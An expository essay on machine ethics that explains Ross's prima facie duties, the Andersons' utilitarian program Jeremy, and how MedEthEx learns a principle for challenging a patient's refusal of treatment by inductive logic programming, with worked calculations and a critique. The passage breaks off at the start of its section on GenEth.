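# Machine Ethics from Prima Facie Duties: Learning Principles by Inductive Logic Programming, and the Objection from Moral Intuition

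## Conflicting duties and the search for a decision procedure

Machine ethics tries to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics, an older field, deals with how people use machines. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, conclude from this difference that someone has to make ethical decision-making computable, at least to some degree. Since the mid-2000s, the Andersons have built programs that weigh several moral duties against one another. They have each program derive the weighing from cases that ethicists have already judged, using a machine-learning technique called inductive logic programming (ILP), instead of writing it in by hand. Critics object that such a program depends throughout on moral intuition, that is, on judgments of right and wrong that nobody has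 inferred from a further argument.

### Ross's seven duties

The programs are based on a moral theory that the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross set out in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross thought that the leading theories of his day were each too simple. Kant held that a duty such as relieving distress can never override certain other duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross argued that we have several duties of different kinds, that they often conflict, and that any of them can be overridden.

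The Andersons illustrate this with an everyday conflict. Suppose a man has promised his elderly parents that he will clear their overflowing gutters today. Just as he is leaving, a friend calls. Her car has broken down some distance away, she needs a ride, and she reminds him that he owes her a favour. He has a reason to go to his parents and a reason to go to his friend, but he cannot do both.

Each of these reasons is what Ross called a prima facie duty: a moral obligation that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation at hand. His own definition is a little more exact. An act has this character in virtue of being of a certain kind, for instance the keeping of a promise, and it would be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Clearing the gutters would simply be the man's duty if it did not also mean leaving his friend at the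 roadside. Ross listed the following duties and claimed neither completeness nor finality for the list:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie
- reparation: making up for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude: returning services that others have done for us
- justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match merit
- beneficence: improving the condition of others in virtue, intelligence or pleasure
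- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. If the man rightly drives to his friend, the promise to his parents still matters, and he should feel some compunction and make it up to them. Ross compared the duties to forces acting on a body. Gravity towards one object gives the body a tendency to move in that direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Similarly, one feature of an act is enough to make it prima facie right, but what a person ought to do all things considered depends on the whole nature of the act.

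Ross gave different accounts of how we know our prima facie duties and how we know the verdicts in particular cases, and the Andersons' project starts from that difference. He thought it self-evident, like a mathematical axiom, that keeping a promise is prima facie right, though people come to see this through particular cases. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that it is the nature of two and two to make four. In the same way, people see that one promise counts, then another, and come to see that promises as such count. Ross admitted that he had no proof for readers who did not find this evident and could only ask them to think again.

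For Ross, a verdict in a particular conflict of duties is "probable opinion" rather than certain knowledge. A statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises, and "he ought to fetch his friend" meets neither condition. When an act is prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another, we know that we are taking a moral risk whichever way we choose. Even when we notice no conflict, the act will affect people in ways we cannot trace. And no principle lets us derive an overall answer from the separate duties, just as we cannot judge how beautiful a poem is by adding up its beauties and defects.

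Ross held that the duty of non-maleficence is stronger than the duty of beneficence, so we should not, in general, kill one person to keep another alive. He also considered the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services very stringent. Beyond that, he thought no general rules were possible, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. He wrote that our sense of what to do in the circumstances is "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have to our duty". Ross's ranking of duties is too rough to settle the case of the gutters, because the promise to the parents and the favour owed to the friend both fall in the stringent group.

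### Four requirements, and the gap in Ross

Ross anticipated the objection that his theory gives us no principle for finding our actual duty. He replied that Moore's theory has the same problem, because anyone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure has to rely on an opinion that one of them is the greater good. This seems a fair reply to Moore, but it has less force against someone who counts pleasure as the only good. Ross's main reply to that view was that the effects of our actions on pleasure are too varied for anyone to readily use pleasure as a test.

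For someone who wants to program a machine, it hardly matters that the rival theories share the problem. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) (the third author, Chris Armen, is a computer scientist) set four requirements for a theory of right action:

- Consistency: the theory never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances.
- Completeness: it yields an answer in any ethical dilemma in which we might find ourselves.
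- Practicality: people can actually follow it.
- Agreement with intuition: the actions it requires and forbids match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Anderson and colleagues argue that Ross's theory can fail all four without a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. They mainly object that appealing to intuition lets a person "rationalize doing whatever you feel like doing". The man who would rather not climb a ladder can declare that gratitude to his friend is his strongest duty today, and nothing in the theory shows that he is wrong. Anderson and Anderson add that people may have no intuition about a given conflict, or may have different ones, and that advice to consult one's intuition is useless to a machine.

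Ross can answer some of these criticisms. He distinguished prima facie rightness from actual rightness so that an act could be both prima facie right and prima facie wrong without contradiction, as two forces can pull on one body. This answers the charge that his theory is inconsistent because one duty could make an action right while another makes it wrong. He also asked people to reflect as fully as possible on every aspect of an act before trusting their judgment of it, so he did not license whatever a person feels like doing. A narrower objection remains, and it is enough to cause a problem for anyone building a machine. Ross gives no step-by-step procedure for reaching a verdict from the duties, so nobody can check another person's weighing or program it.

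One can test a theory for consistency by looking for contradictions, and for completeness by looking for dilemmas it leaves open, but testing it for agreement with intuition, the fourth requirement, means asking ethicists what they think. Intuition is therefore part of the standard of success before any program has learned anything, and a theory that contradicted the settled judgment of ethicists would count as a failure even if the ethicists were mistaken. Ross would have approved, since he regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, comparable to sense-perceptions in natural science, though he allowed that some must be rejected when they conflict with convictions that better survive reflection.

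### Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure

Before turning to Ross, the Andersons began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that looks easiest to compute. It holds that an action is right when, of all the actions open to the agent, it is likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's creators, called this calculation "moral arithmetic", and the Andersons named their program Jeremy. Their project site, Machine Ethics, lists the program under a 2004 workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, present Jeremy as proof that a program can compute the correct action according to a well-known ethical theory.

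The user describes each possible action and names each person it affects. For each person the user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products:

$$\text{net pleasure of an action} = \sum_{\text{persons}} \text{pleasure} \times \text{likelihood}$$

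The action with the highest total is the right one, and actions that tie for the highest total are equally right. The man with the gutters might enter these invented estimates:

| Person | Clear the gutters | Fetch the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Father | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Friend | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.6 |

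Jeremy's answer would be that he should go to his parents. If he decides that they are not very likely to mind, the two entries of −0.5 become −0.2, the total for fetching the friend rises to 1.2, and the answer changes to that option. The table has no entry for the promise itself, which counts only through the displeasure that breaking it would cause.

Anderson and colleagues saw advantages in having a machine apply act utilitarianism. It calculates strictly where people estimate, can be impartial, and can consider every possible action. They judged the theory consistent, complete and capable of being made practical, and rejected it only because it failed the fourth requirement. They say most ethicists believe that act utilitarianism permits violating individual rights whenever this produces a higher total, and their example is killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.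 If death is entered in Jeremy as 2 units of displeasure, survival as 2 units of pleasure, and every outcome as very likely, killing the one scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and refraining scores −6.4, so the program would recommend the killing.

Ross made another argument to the same effect against Moore's version of utilitarianism, which counts all kinds of good and not only pleasure. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that doing something else would produce 1,001 units for another person to whom we have promised nothing. Hardly anyone thinks that the extra unit obliges us to break the promise. Utilitarians reply that the sums are incomplete, because keeping a promise also strengthens general confidence in promises (add *x*) and breaking one weakens it (subtract *y*). Ross accepted this and changed the example so that the immediate good of breaking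 the promise is 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as you like. After the loss of *y*, the net good is 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which still exceeds the 1,000 + *x* from keeping the promise, so the utilitarian must break it for the sake of *z*. Ross also considered two men dying alone together, one of whom has made a promise to the other. Breaking this promise would not weaken general confidence in promises, yet the duty to keep it seems to remain.

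This argument, like the Andersons' example, works only for readers who share the intuition. A determined utilitarian can accept the result and reject the intuition. The Andersons kept the intuition and rejected utilitarianism, but they retained three of the factors used in Jeremy. The intensity of an effect, its duration, and the number of people affected became part of how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

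### Generalising from judged cases

Anderson and Anderson now wanted a theory with several prima facie duties, like Ross's, and a procedure for deciding what to do when those duties conflict. For this they turned to John Rawls's 1951 article "Outline for a Decision Procedure for Ethics", which they cite as the source of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. They describe it as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating this until the principle agrees with intuition.

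In their version, Anderson and colleagues first find or construct dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A learning program then abstracts a general principle from those cases. Finally, they test the principle on new cases and refine it wherever it departs from ethicists' judgments. They accept that the program can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree. Where ethicists do not agree, the Andersons think we should probably not allow machines to act at all.

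This loop differs from full reflective equilibrium, in which a person may either revise a principle to fit a judgment about a case or give up the judgment because they find the principle compelling. In the Andersons' three steps, only the principle changes when it conflicts with an ethicist's judgment. The ethicists can reconsider a case among themselves, but no step in the method calls for it.

### Inductive logic programming

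ILP is a way of learning a relation from examples. The trainer supplies positive examples, in which the relation holds, and negative ones, in which it does not. The program looks for rules in the form of Horn clauses. A clause of this kind has a single conclusion, which holds whenever every condition on its list holds, and there may be several clauses with the same conclusion, so that satisfying any one of them is enough. A set of clauses is complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. (These words have nothing to do with the completeness and consistency that the Andersons require of an ethical theory. Here they describe only the fit between the rules and the training examples.)

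A card game makes a convenient illustration. Say that hearts are trumps and that the learner has to discover when one card beats another. It gets two positive examples: the nine of clubs beats the four of clubs, and the two of hearts beats the king of clubs. Reversing each pair gives two negative examples. The rule "the higher card wins" fails on both counts. It misses the victory of the two of hearts, so it is incomplete, and it wrongly lets the king of clubs beat the two of hearts, so it is inconsistent. A pair of clauses does better:

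- X beats Y if X is a heart.
- X beats Y if X and Y are of the same suit and X is higher.

Together these clauses cover both positive examples and neither negative one. But they are wrong about the game, because the first clause allows the two of hearts to beat the nine of hearts, which no example so far has ruled out. Once the trainer adds that pair as a negative example, the learner has to tighten the first clause to "X is a heart and Y is not". A complete and consistent set of rules can still go wrong on the next case, and its quality depends a good deal on which examples the trainer chose.

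In the Andersons' ethical programs, actions replace cards, and the relation to learn is that one action is ethically preferable to another. Anderson and colleagues give several reasons for using ILP instead of the more obvious method of assigning each duty a fixed weight and adding up. Nobody knows in advance how the relations between duties are structured, for instance whether they are transitive or whether they form only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. In the card game, the nine of clubs and the four of diamonds could be such a pair, but a scoring system would rank one above the other unless their scores tied. The researchers judged fixed weights too inexpressive for such relations. Clauses also let a program check automatically that a principle is consistent across all cases, and they make it easier for people to consult and update the background knowledge about duties.

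### The four principles of biomedical ethics

Ross's seven duties would have made a large first experiment, so the Andersons took a smaller set from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) uses four principles. Three are Ross's own: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and justice (distributing health care and its burdens fairly). The fourth, respect for autonomy, reflects medicine's shift from paternalism towards giving patients an active part in decisions. On the account Anderson and colleagues use, a patient's decision is fully autonomous if it rests on sufficient understanding of the medical situation and of what forgoing treatment would mean, and if it is sufficiently free of external and internal constraints. External constraints include pressure from relatives and lack of money, while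 internal ones include pain, the effects of medication and irrational fear.

Beauchamp and Childress, like Ross, give no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, so a program still had something to learn. Biomedical ethics was also a practical choice because Susan Anderson had a background in it and health workers usually have the information needed to judge how far a duty is at stake. Most important, the method learns from consensus, and the Andersons believed that ethicists agree more about medical cases than about cases in other areas of applied ethics. They attributed this agreement to the field having grown up around pressing problems in hospitals and its members having argued over specific cases for years. MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers whose patients refuse treatment, used three of the four principles, leaving out justice.

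## MedEthEx: learning when to challenge a patient's refusal

MedEthEx gives advice on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker always has two options: accept the refusal as final, or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on him is not considered. Accepting the refusal respects the patient's control over his own body. But the worker may doubt that the refusal is fully autonomous, perhaps because the patient has misunderstood something, and accepting it could then let him suffer because of a mistake.

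Anderson and colleagues had practical reasons for building an adviser before a machine that acts by itself. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited number of situations, ask its users for the facts of a case, and hand a question back to them when ethicists disagree about the answer. The researchers also expected the public to accept a machine that gives ethical advice more readily than one that tries to behave ethically itself. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, 2006) describes the system as a useful first step towards machines that can deal with people in need of health care in an ethically sensitive way.

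### Turning a refusal into numbers

MedEthEx represents a case as six whole numbers, one for each of three duties under each of the two actions. Each number is a duty value, which runs from −2 to +2 and expresses how far the action violates or satisfies the duty. For this dilemma, Anderson and colleagues gave the values specific meanings:

| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
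|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | This action will likely cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented | The other action would likely have improved the patient's quality of life significantly | (not used) |
| −1 | This action will likely cause some harm that the worker could have prevented | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
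| 0 | This action is not likely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | (not used) |
| +1 | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve it significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |

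Respect for autonomy is never 0, because the patient's autonomy is always at stake here, and never −2, because nobody forces the treatment.

The scale already contains some moral judgments. A worker who accepts the refusal of a life-saving drug gets −2 for nonmaleficence, although the disease kills the patient. Ross defined non-maleficence as a duty not to injure others, and might well have put saving someone from a disease under beneficence. The scale also gives trying again full credit for the harm that the treatment would prevent, even if the patient is very unlikely to agree. By contrast, Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, had its user enter how likely each effect was.

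With these definitions there are exactly 18 possible cases. The two actions always have opposite values for nonmaleficence and beneficence. For example, if the treatment would prevent some harm, trying again gets +1 and accepting gets −1. A case therefore depends only on how much harm the treatment would prevent (none, some or severe), how much it would improve the patient's quality of life (not at all, somewhat or significantly), and whether the worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

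Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the judgment of their own project's ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus.

### Four judged cases

The researchers trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 cases and gave each of them a story.

In the antibiotic case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him if untreated, and an antibiotic is almost certain to cure it. He refuses the drug because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The worker should accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

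In the virus case, a patient refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. He has heard untrue rumours that the drug is unsafe, so his decision is not fully autonomous. The worker should still accept his refusal, because the drug would do too little good to justify pressing him.

In the chemotherapy case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The worker should try again to change his mind, because without treatment he will die sooner and lose time he might later have wanted.

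In the surgery case, a patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face, and other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it. He refuses simple and safe cosmetic surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor believes that depression is causing the refusal and that the operation could vastly improve his life. Here too, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

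The program works with duty differentials, which are the duty values of one action minus those of the other. The last column shows the better action's values minus the worse action's. The three numbers in each bracket are the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
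| Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

A positive number favours the better action and a negative number favours the worse one. In the antibiotic case, nonmaleficence and beneficence both favour trying again as strongly as possible, and only autonomy favours accepting the refusal.

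### How the program finds its clauses

The relation that MedEthEx has to learn is called *supersedes*. The statement supersedes(Action1, Action2) is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. Each story supplies a positive case, with the better action listed first, and a negative case, with the order reversed. Swapping the actions changes the sign of every differential, so the four negative cases are:

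- antibiotic reversed: (4, 4, −3)
- virus reversed: (0, 2, −2)
- chemotherapy reversed: (−2, −2, 2)
- surgery reversed: (0, −4, 2)

The program must find a set of clauses that covers the four positive cases and none of the negative ones. Each clause sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials, and a pair of actions satisfies the clause only if it meets all three bounds. Since no differential can fall below −4, a bound of −4 excludes nothing. The program starts with the most general hypothesis, that every action supersedes every other, and makes it more specific only as needed to exclude the negative cases.

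One can reproduce the published clauses by hand, starting from the virus case, (0, −2, 2), with all three bounds set to −4. At these bounds the clause covers every case, including the four negative ones. The reversed antibiotic and virus cases are at least as high as the virus case in nonmaleficence and higher in beneficence, so only a bound on autonomy can exclude them. The larger of their autonomy differentials is −2, so the bound has to rise to −1. The reversed chemotherapy case, (−2, −2, 2), differs from the virus case only in nonmaleficence, and a bound of −1 there excludes it. The reversed surgery case, (0, −4, 2), differs only in beneficence, where a bound of −3 is enough.

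For the antibiotic case, the differentials for nonmaleficence and beneficence are already at −4, so those bounds cannot rise without losing the case. The only way to shut out the reversed chemotherapy and surgery cases, which both have an autonomy differential of 2, is to require at least 3 for autonomy. The same procedure gives one clause each for chemotherapy and surgery. Together the four make up the learned principle that Anderson and colleagues published. Action1 supersedes Action2 if at least one of these lines is true:

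$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{full autonomy:}\quad & \Delta N \ge -4,\ \ \Delta B \ge -4,\ \ \Delta A \ge 3\\
\text{low stakes:}\quad & \Delta N \ge -1,\ \ \Delta B \ge -3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -1\\
\text{harm:}\quad & \Delta N \ge 1,\ \ \Delta B \ge -4,\ \ \Delta A \ge -2\\
\text{benefit:}\quad & \Delta N \ge -4,\ \ \Delta B \ge 3,\ \ \Delta A \ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

ΔN, ΔB and ΔA are the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The original clauses have no names, so the names above describe what each clause does in the patient's dilemma. The clauses come from the antibiotic, virus, chemotherapy and surgery cases, respectively.

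Suppose a patient feels well and refuses tablets for high blood pressure because of a false rumour about them. Without the tablets he will probably suffer some harm, but taking them will not make him feel any better. Trying again has the values (1, 0, −1) and accepting has (−1, 0, 1), so the differentials for trying again over accepting are (2, 0, −2). The full-autonomy clause fails because −2 is less than 3, and the low-stakes clause fails because −2 is less than −1. The harm clause succeeds because 2 is at least 1, 0 is at least −4, and −2 is at least −2. Trying again therefore supersedes accepting. In the opposite order the differentials are (−2, 0, 2) and all four clauses fail, so the advice is to try again.

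MedEthEx would do this arithmetic for a health worker, using an interface that asks questions about the patient. Its designers based the interface on what ethicists know about this kind of dilemma. For each duty, the interface follows a small network of questions (a finite-state automaton) in which each answer leads either to another question or to a duty value. The program then tests the *supersedes* relation by resolution, an automatic method of proving theorems, and recommends an action if it supersedes every other.

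### What the principle says about the 18 cases

Anderson and colleagues state the learned principle as a rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

When the decision is fully autonomous, the worker should accept it in all nine combinations of harm and benefit. When it is not, the answers are these:

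| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The full-autonomy clause covers the nine cases of full autonomy. The low-stakes clause adds the two "accept" cells in the table, the harm clause adds the six cells in the lower two rows, and the benefit clause adds the remaining case, surgery. Together they cover all 18 cases. No clause covers any of the 18 in reverse, so the learned principle is complete and consistent for the whole dilemma, not only the four training cases.

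Anderson and colleagues count the generalisation from four cases to all 18 as support for their approach, but most of it follows from common sense. If an action is preferable in one case, it should also be preferable in any case where every differential is at least as high. The researchers point this out themselves for the full-autonomy clause. The antibiotic case is the hardest test of a fully autonomous refusal, since the treatment would prevent severe harm and bring a significant benefit. If the worker should accept the refusal even there, the worker should also accept it in the other eight fully autonomous cases. By the same reasoning, the answer to one more case follows from the virus case, and the answers to three more follow from the chemotherapy case. Together these make up 12 of the 14 cases that the program had not seen.

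In the other two cases, the treatment would prevent some or severe harm but would not improve the patient's quality of life. The blood-pressure patient is one of them. The chemotherapy patient stood to suffer some harm and also lose some benefit, and the training cases don't show whether the harm alone would have been enough to justify challenging the refusal. The program covered the two cases anyway, because it leaves beneficence unbounded unless a negative case requires a bound. Anderson and colleagues call this kind of extension "somewhat speculative" when they discuss the low-stakes clause, and say that the program will correct a clause if it later meets a negative case that the clause covers. Here the extension matched the ethicists' judgment. The phrase "any violation of nonmaleficence" in the learned principle depends on this extension, because the training cases are equally consistent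 with "some harm together with some lost benefit".

A much simpler rule, to accept every fully autonomous refusal and challenge every other one, would differ from the ethicists' answers in only two of the 18 cases, the two "accept" cells in the table. MedEthEx adds the advice not to press a patient whose reasons are poor when little depends on the decision. This is sensible, but it is a smaller result than 18 correct answers might suggest. The check on the 14 unseen cases was also not independent, since the same ethicists supplied the answers for those cases and for training.

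Anderson and colleagues also say that the principle supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence carries more weight than beneficence. It does in one respect, since some harm is enough to justify challenging a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous, whereas the loss of some benefit is not. But the two duties never conflict in this dilemma, because preventing harm and providing benefit are both reasons to try again. The 18 cases only compare each duty with autonomy, so they cannot show which of the two should take priority when a patient has to choose between a safer treatment and a more beneficial one.

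### Would fixed weights have worked?

With fixed weights, a program would multiply each duty differential by its weight and prefer the first action if the sum is positive. Anderson and colleagues rejected this method as too inexpressive. Their article cites one of their 2005 papers for this claim rather than proving it, but a reader can construct a proof from the training cases.

Call the weights *n* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. The chemotherapy and antibiotic cases then require:

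$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{chemotherapy:}\quad & 2n + 2b - 2a > 0\\
\text{antibiotic:}\quad & -4n - 4b + 3a > 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Doubling the first line gives 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. The second line is 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Together they imply that 3*a* > 4*a*, which is true only if *a* is negative, meaning that respecting autonomy would count against an action. But the virus case requires *a* > *b* and the surgery case requires 2*b* > *a*, so 2*b* > *b*. Then *b* must be positive, and so must *a*, so no set of weights fits all four cases.

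So the claim is true for the numbers that Anderson and colleagues used, but it depends heavily on them. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, however much harm it may lead to. But the scale gives respect for a fully autonomous decision only one point more than respect for a doubtful one (+2 instead of +1). A weighted sum cannot make this one point decisive without also giving too much weight to doubtful refusals.

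Suppose that following a fully autonomous decision counted as +6, with every other value unchanged. The autonomy differential in the fully autonomous cases would be 7 instead of 3, and the weights *n* = 11, *b* = 6 and *a* = 10 would fit all 18 cases. It is enough to check the closest ones:

| Case | For accepting | For trying again | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous, severe harm and significant benefit at stake | 10 × 7 = 70 | 11 × 4 + 6 × 4 = 68 | Accept |
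| Not fully autonomous, only some benefit at stake | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 2 = 12 | Accept |
| Not fully autonomous, only significant benefit at stake | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | Try again |
| Not fully autonomous, only some harm at stake | 10 × 2 = 20 | 11 × 2 = 22 | Try again |

Every other case is at least as clear as one of these. Full autonomy needs a value above 5, and any such value works with suitable weights. Trying again with the blood-pressure patient is justified only if *n* is greater than *a*, and the surgery case requires *b* to be more than half of *a*. In the antibiotic case, the duties opposing autonomy then add up to more than 6*a*, so the autonomy differential must be greater than 6.

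This weakens the argument for ILP but does not refute it. The ethicists' verdicts in this dilemma are compatible with adding up weighted duties, and only the decision to space the levels of autonomy evenly rules out weights. On the other hand, nobody had a reason to choose 6 before seeing the verdicts, and the clauses fit the verdicts with the scale unchanged. Someone who used weights would have to learn both the weights and the spacing of the scale from the cases.

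Other researchers in machine ethics have kept the idea of weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, combines argumentation theory and machine learning with a philosophical account in which reasons of different strengths together determine whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible.

### When each action supersedes the other

An advantage of fixed weights over the clauses is that they can't rank two actions each above the other, since only one can have the higher score. A set of separate lower bounds, which is what the clauses provide, doesn't guarantee this.

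Consider two actions whose differentials are (1, −3, −1). They might come from an action X with the values (1, −1, 0) and an action Y with the values (0, 2, 1). The low-stakes clause requires at least −1 for nonmaleficence, −3 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, and X over Y meets all three bounds. In the opposite order the differentials are (−1, 3, 1), which also meet all three. According to the learned principle, X is ethically preferable to Y and Y is ethically preferable to X. (This example does not appear in the article by Anderson and colleagues, and neither do the counts below, but anyone can check them against the four clauses.)

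Deleting the low-stakes clause would not solve the problem. X is one point better in nonmaleficence, so it also satisfies the harm clause, which ignores beneficence. Y is three points better in beneficence, so it also satisfies the benefit clause, which ignores nonmaleficence. A doctor choosing between a safer drug and one that would do much more for the patient's quality of life could easily face a pair like this. An even simpler example is two actions equal in every duty, whose differentials are (0, 0, 0). These satisfy the low-stakes clause in both orders, so each action is preferable to the other.

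None of this can happen in the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. The differentials for nonmaleficence and beneficence are always even there, because the two actions mirror each other, and they never have opposite signs. The autonomy differential is always 2 or 3 in favour of accepting. But Anderson and colleagues allow each differential to run from −4 to 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, and they present the four clauses as a division of this whole space. Of the 729 combinations, 151 satisfy the principle in both orders. None fails it in both orders, so the principle always favours at least one action, even where the training cases provide no basis for an answer.

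The researchers could reply that they expected to refine the principle as new cases came in. This is a reasonable way to learn, but MedEthEx will keep giving answers until such a case arrives. It recommends an action if that action supersedes all the others, and the article gives no rule for two actions that supersede each other. The problem would also have been easy to find, since an automatic consistency check only has to go through 729 combinations.

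The contradictions come from the program's habit of extending each clause as far as the negative cases allow. A more cautious program could set the bounds at the judged cases themselves. Suppose that the blood-pressure case, (2, 0, −2), replaces the chemotherapy case in training, with the ethicists' answer that the worker should try again. The four cautious clauses then have these lower bounds:

- full autonomy: (−4, −4, 3)
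- low stakes: (0, −2, 2)
- harm: (2, 0, −2)
- benefit: (0, 4, −2)

These clauses give the right answer in all 18 cases, and for none of the 729 combinations do they imply that each of two actions is preferable to the other. However, they give no answer for 199 of the combinations, including (1, −3, −1) and (0, 0, 0). This may be better behaviour for an adviser. Anderson and colleagues wanted MedEthEx to pass a decision to the human user when ethicists have not settled it, and a natural time to do so is when no judged case resembles the pair of actions.

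How much this matters depends on how widely the principle is applied. Anderson and colleagues planned to try it on other dilemmas with the same three duties, and later reused it in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. They also wanted to add justice, the remaining principle of Beauchamp and Childress, if bioethicists agreed on cases that involve it. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes a later algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a wider range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. An adviser with that range would also have to deal with conflicts between preventing harm and doing good, which never arise in MedEthEx's training cases.

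## GenEth: learning the duties as well as the principle, and testing the result on ethicists

MedEthEx's designers decided beforehand which three duties to include and how many points each could score, so the program only had to learn how to weigh them. Outside medicine, a designer seldom has such a list to start from. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that starts without one. An ethicist enters a dilemma, two possible actions and a series of judged cases, and GenEth works out the duties, their scales and the principle as the cases come in. A later journal version (Anderson and Anderson, 2018) again argues that the principles guiding machines should come from a consensus of ethicists.

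The Andersons left the duties open because they wanted to avoid steering the learner towards duties they already had in mind, and because they expected different machines to need different duties. Speed limits, for instance, are relevant to a car but not to a robot that hands out pills.

### How GenEth represents a dilemma

GenEth uses five kinds of object, each defined in terms of the one before:

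- A feature is something about an action that matters ethically, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A duty is an obligation either to maximise or to minimise one feature. If the duty is to maximise, its duty value equals the number for the feature. If the duty is to minimise, the sign changes.
- An action is a list of duty values. Nothing else about it counts.
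- A case is a list of duty differentials between two actions, positive or negative as in MedEthEx.
- A principle has the same form as MedEthEx's, with alternative clauses that set lower bounds on the differentials.

In symbols, with *n* duties and *m* clauses, a principle looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow\ & (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,1})\\
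\vee\ & \dots\\
\vee\ & (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,m} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,m})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) means that action *a*₁ is ethically preferable to action *a*₂, Δ*dᵢ* is the differential for duty *i*, and *vᵢ,ⱼ* is the lower bound that clause *j* sets for that differential. The distinction between features and duties is new, and GenEth requires it because an ethicist may know that a feature matters before anyone has said whether it counts for or against an action.

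Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability not as features in this scheme but as "meta-features", which affect the value a feature has at a given moment. Whatever part of a machine supplies those values is left to account for them.

### Inferring duties from verdicts

In *GENETH*, an earlier article on the program, Anderson and Anderson follow one dialogue from beginning to end. A system reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer or not.

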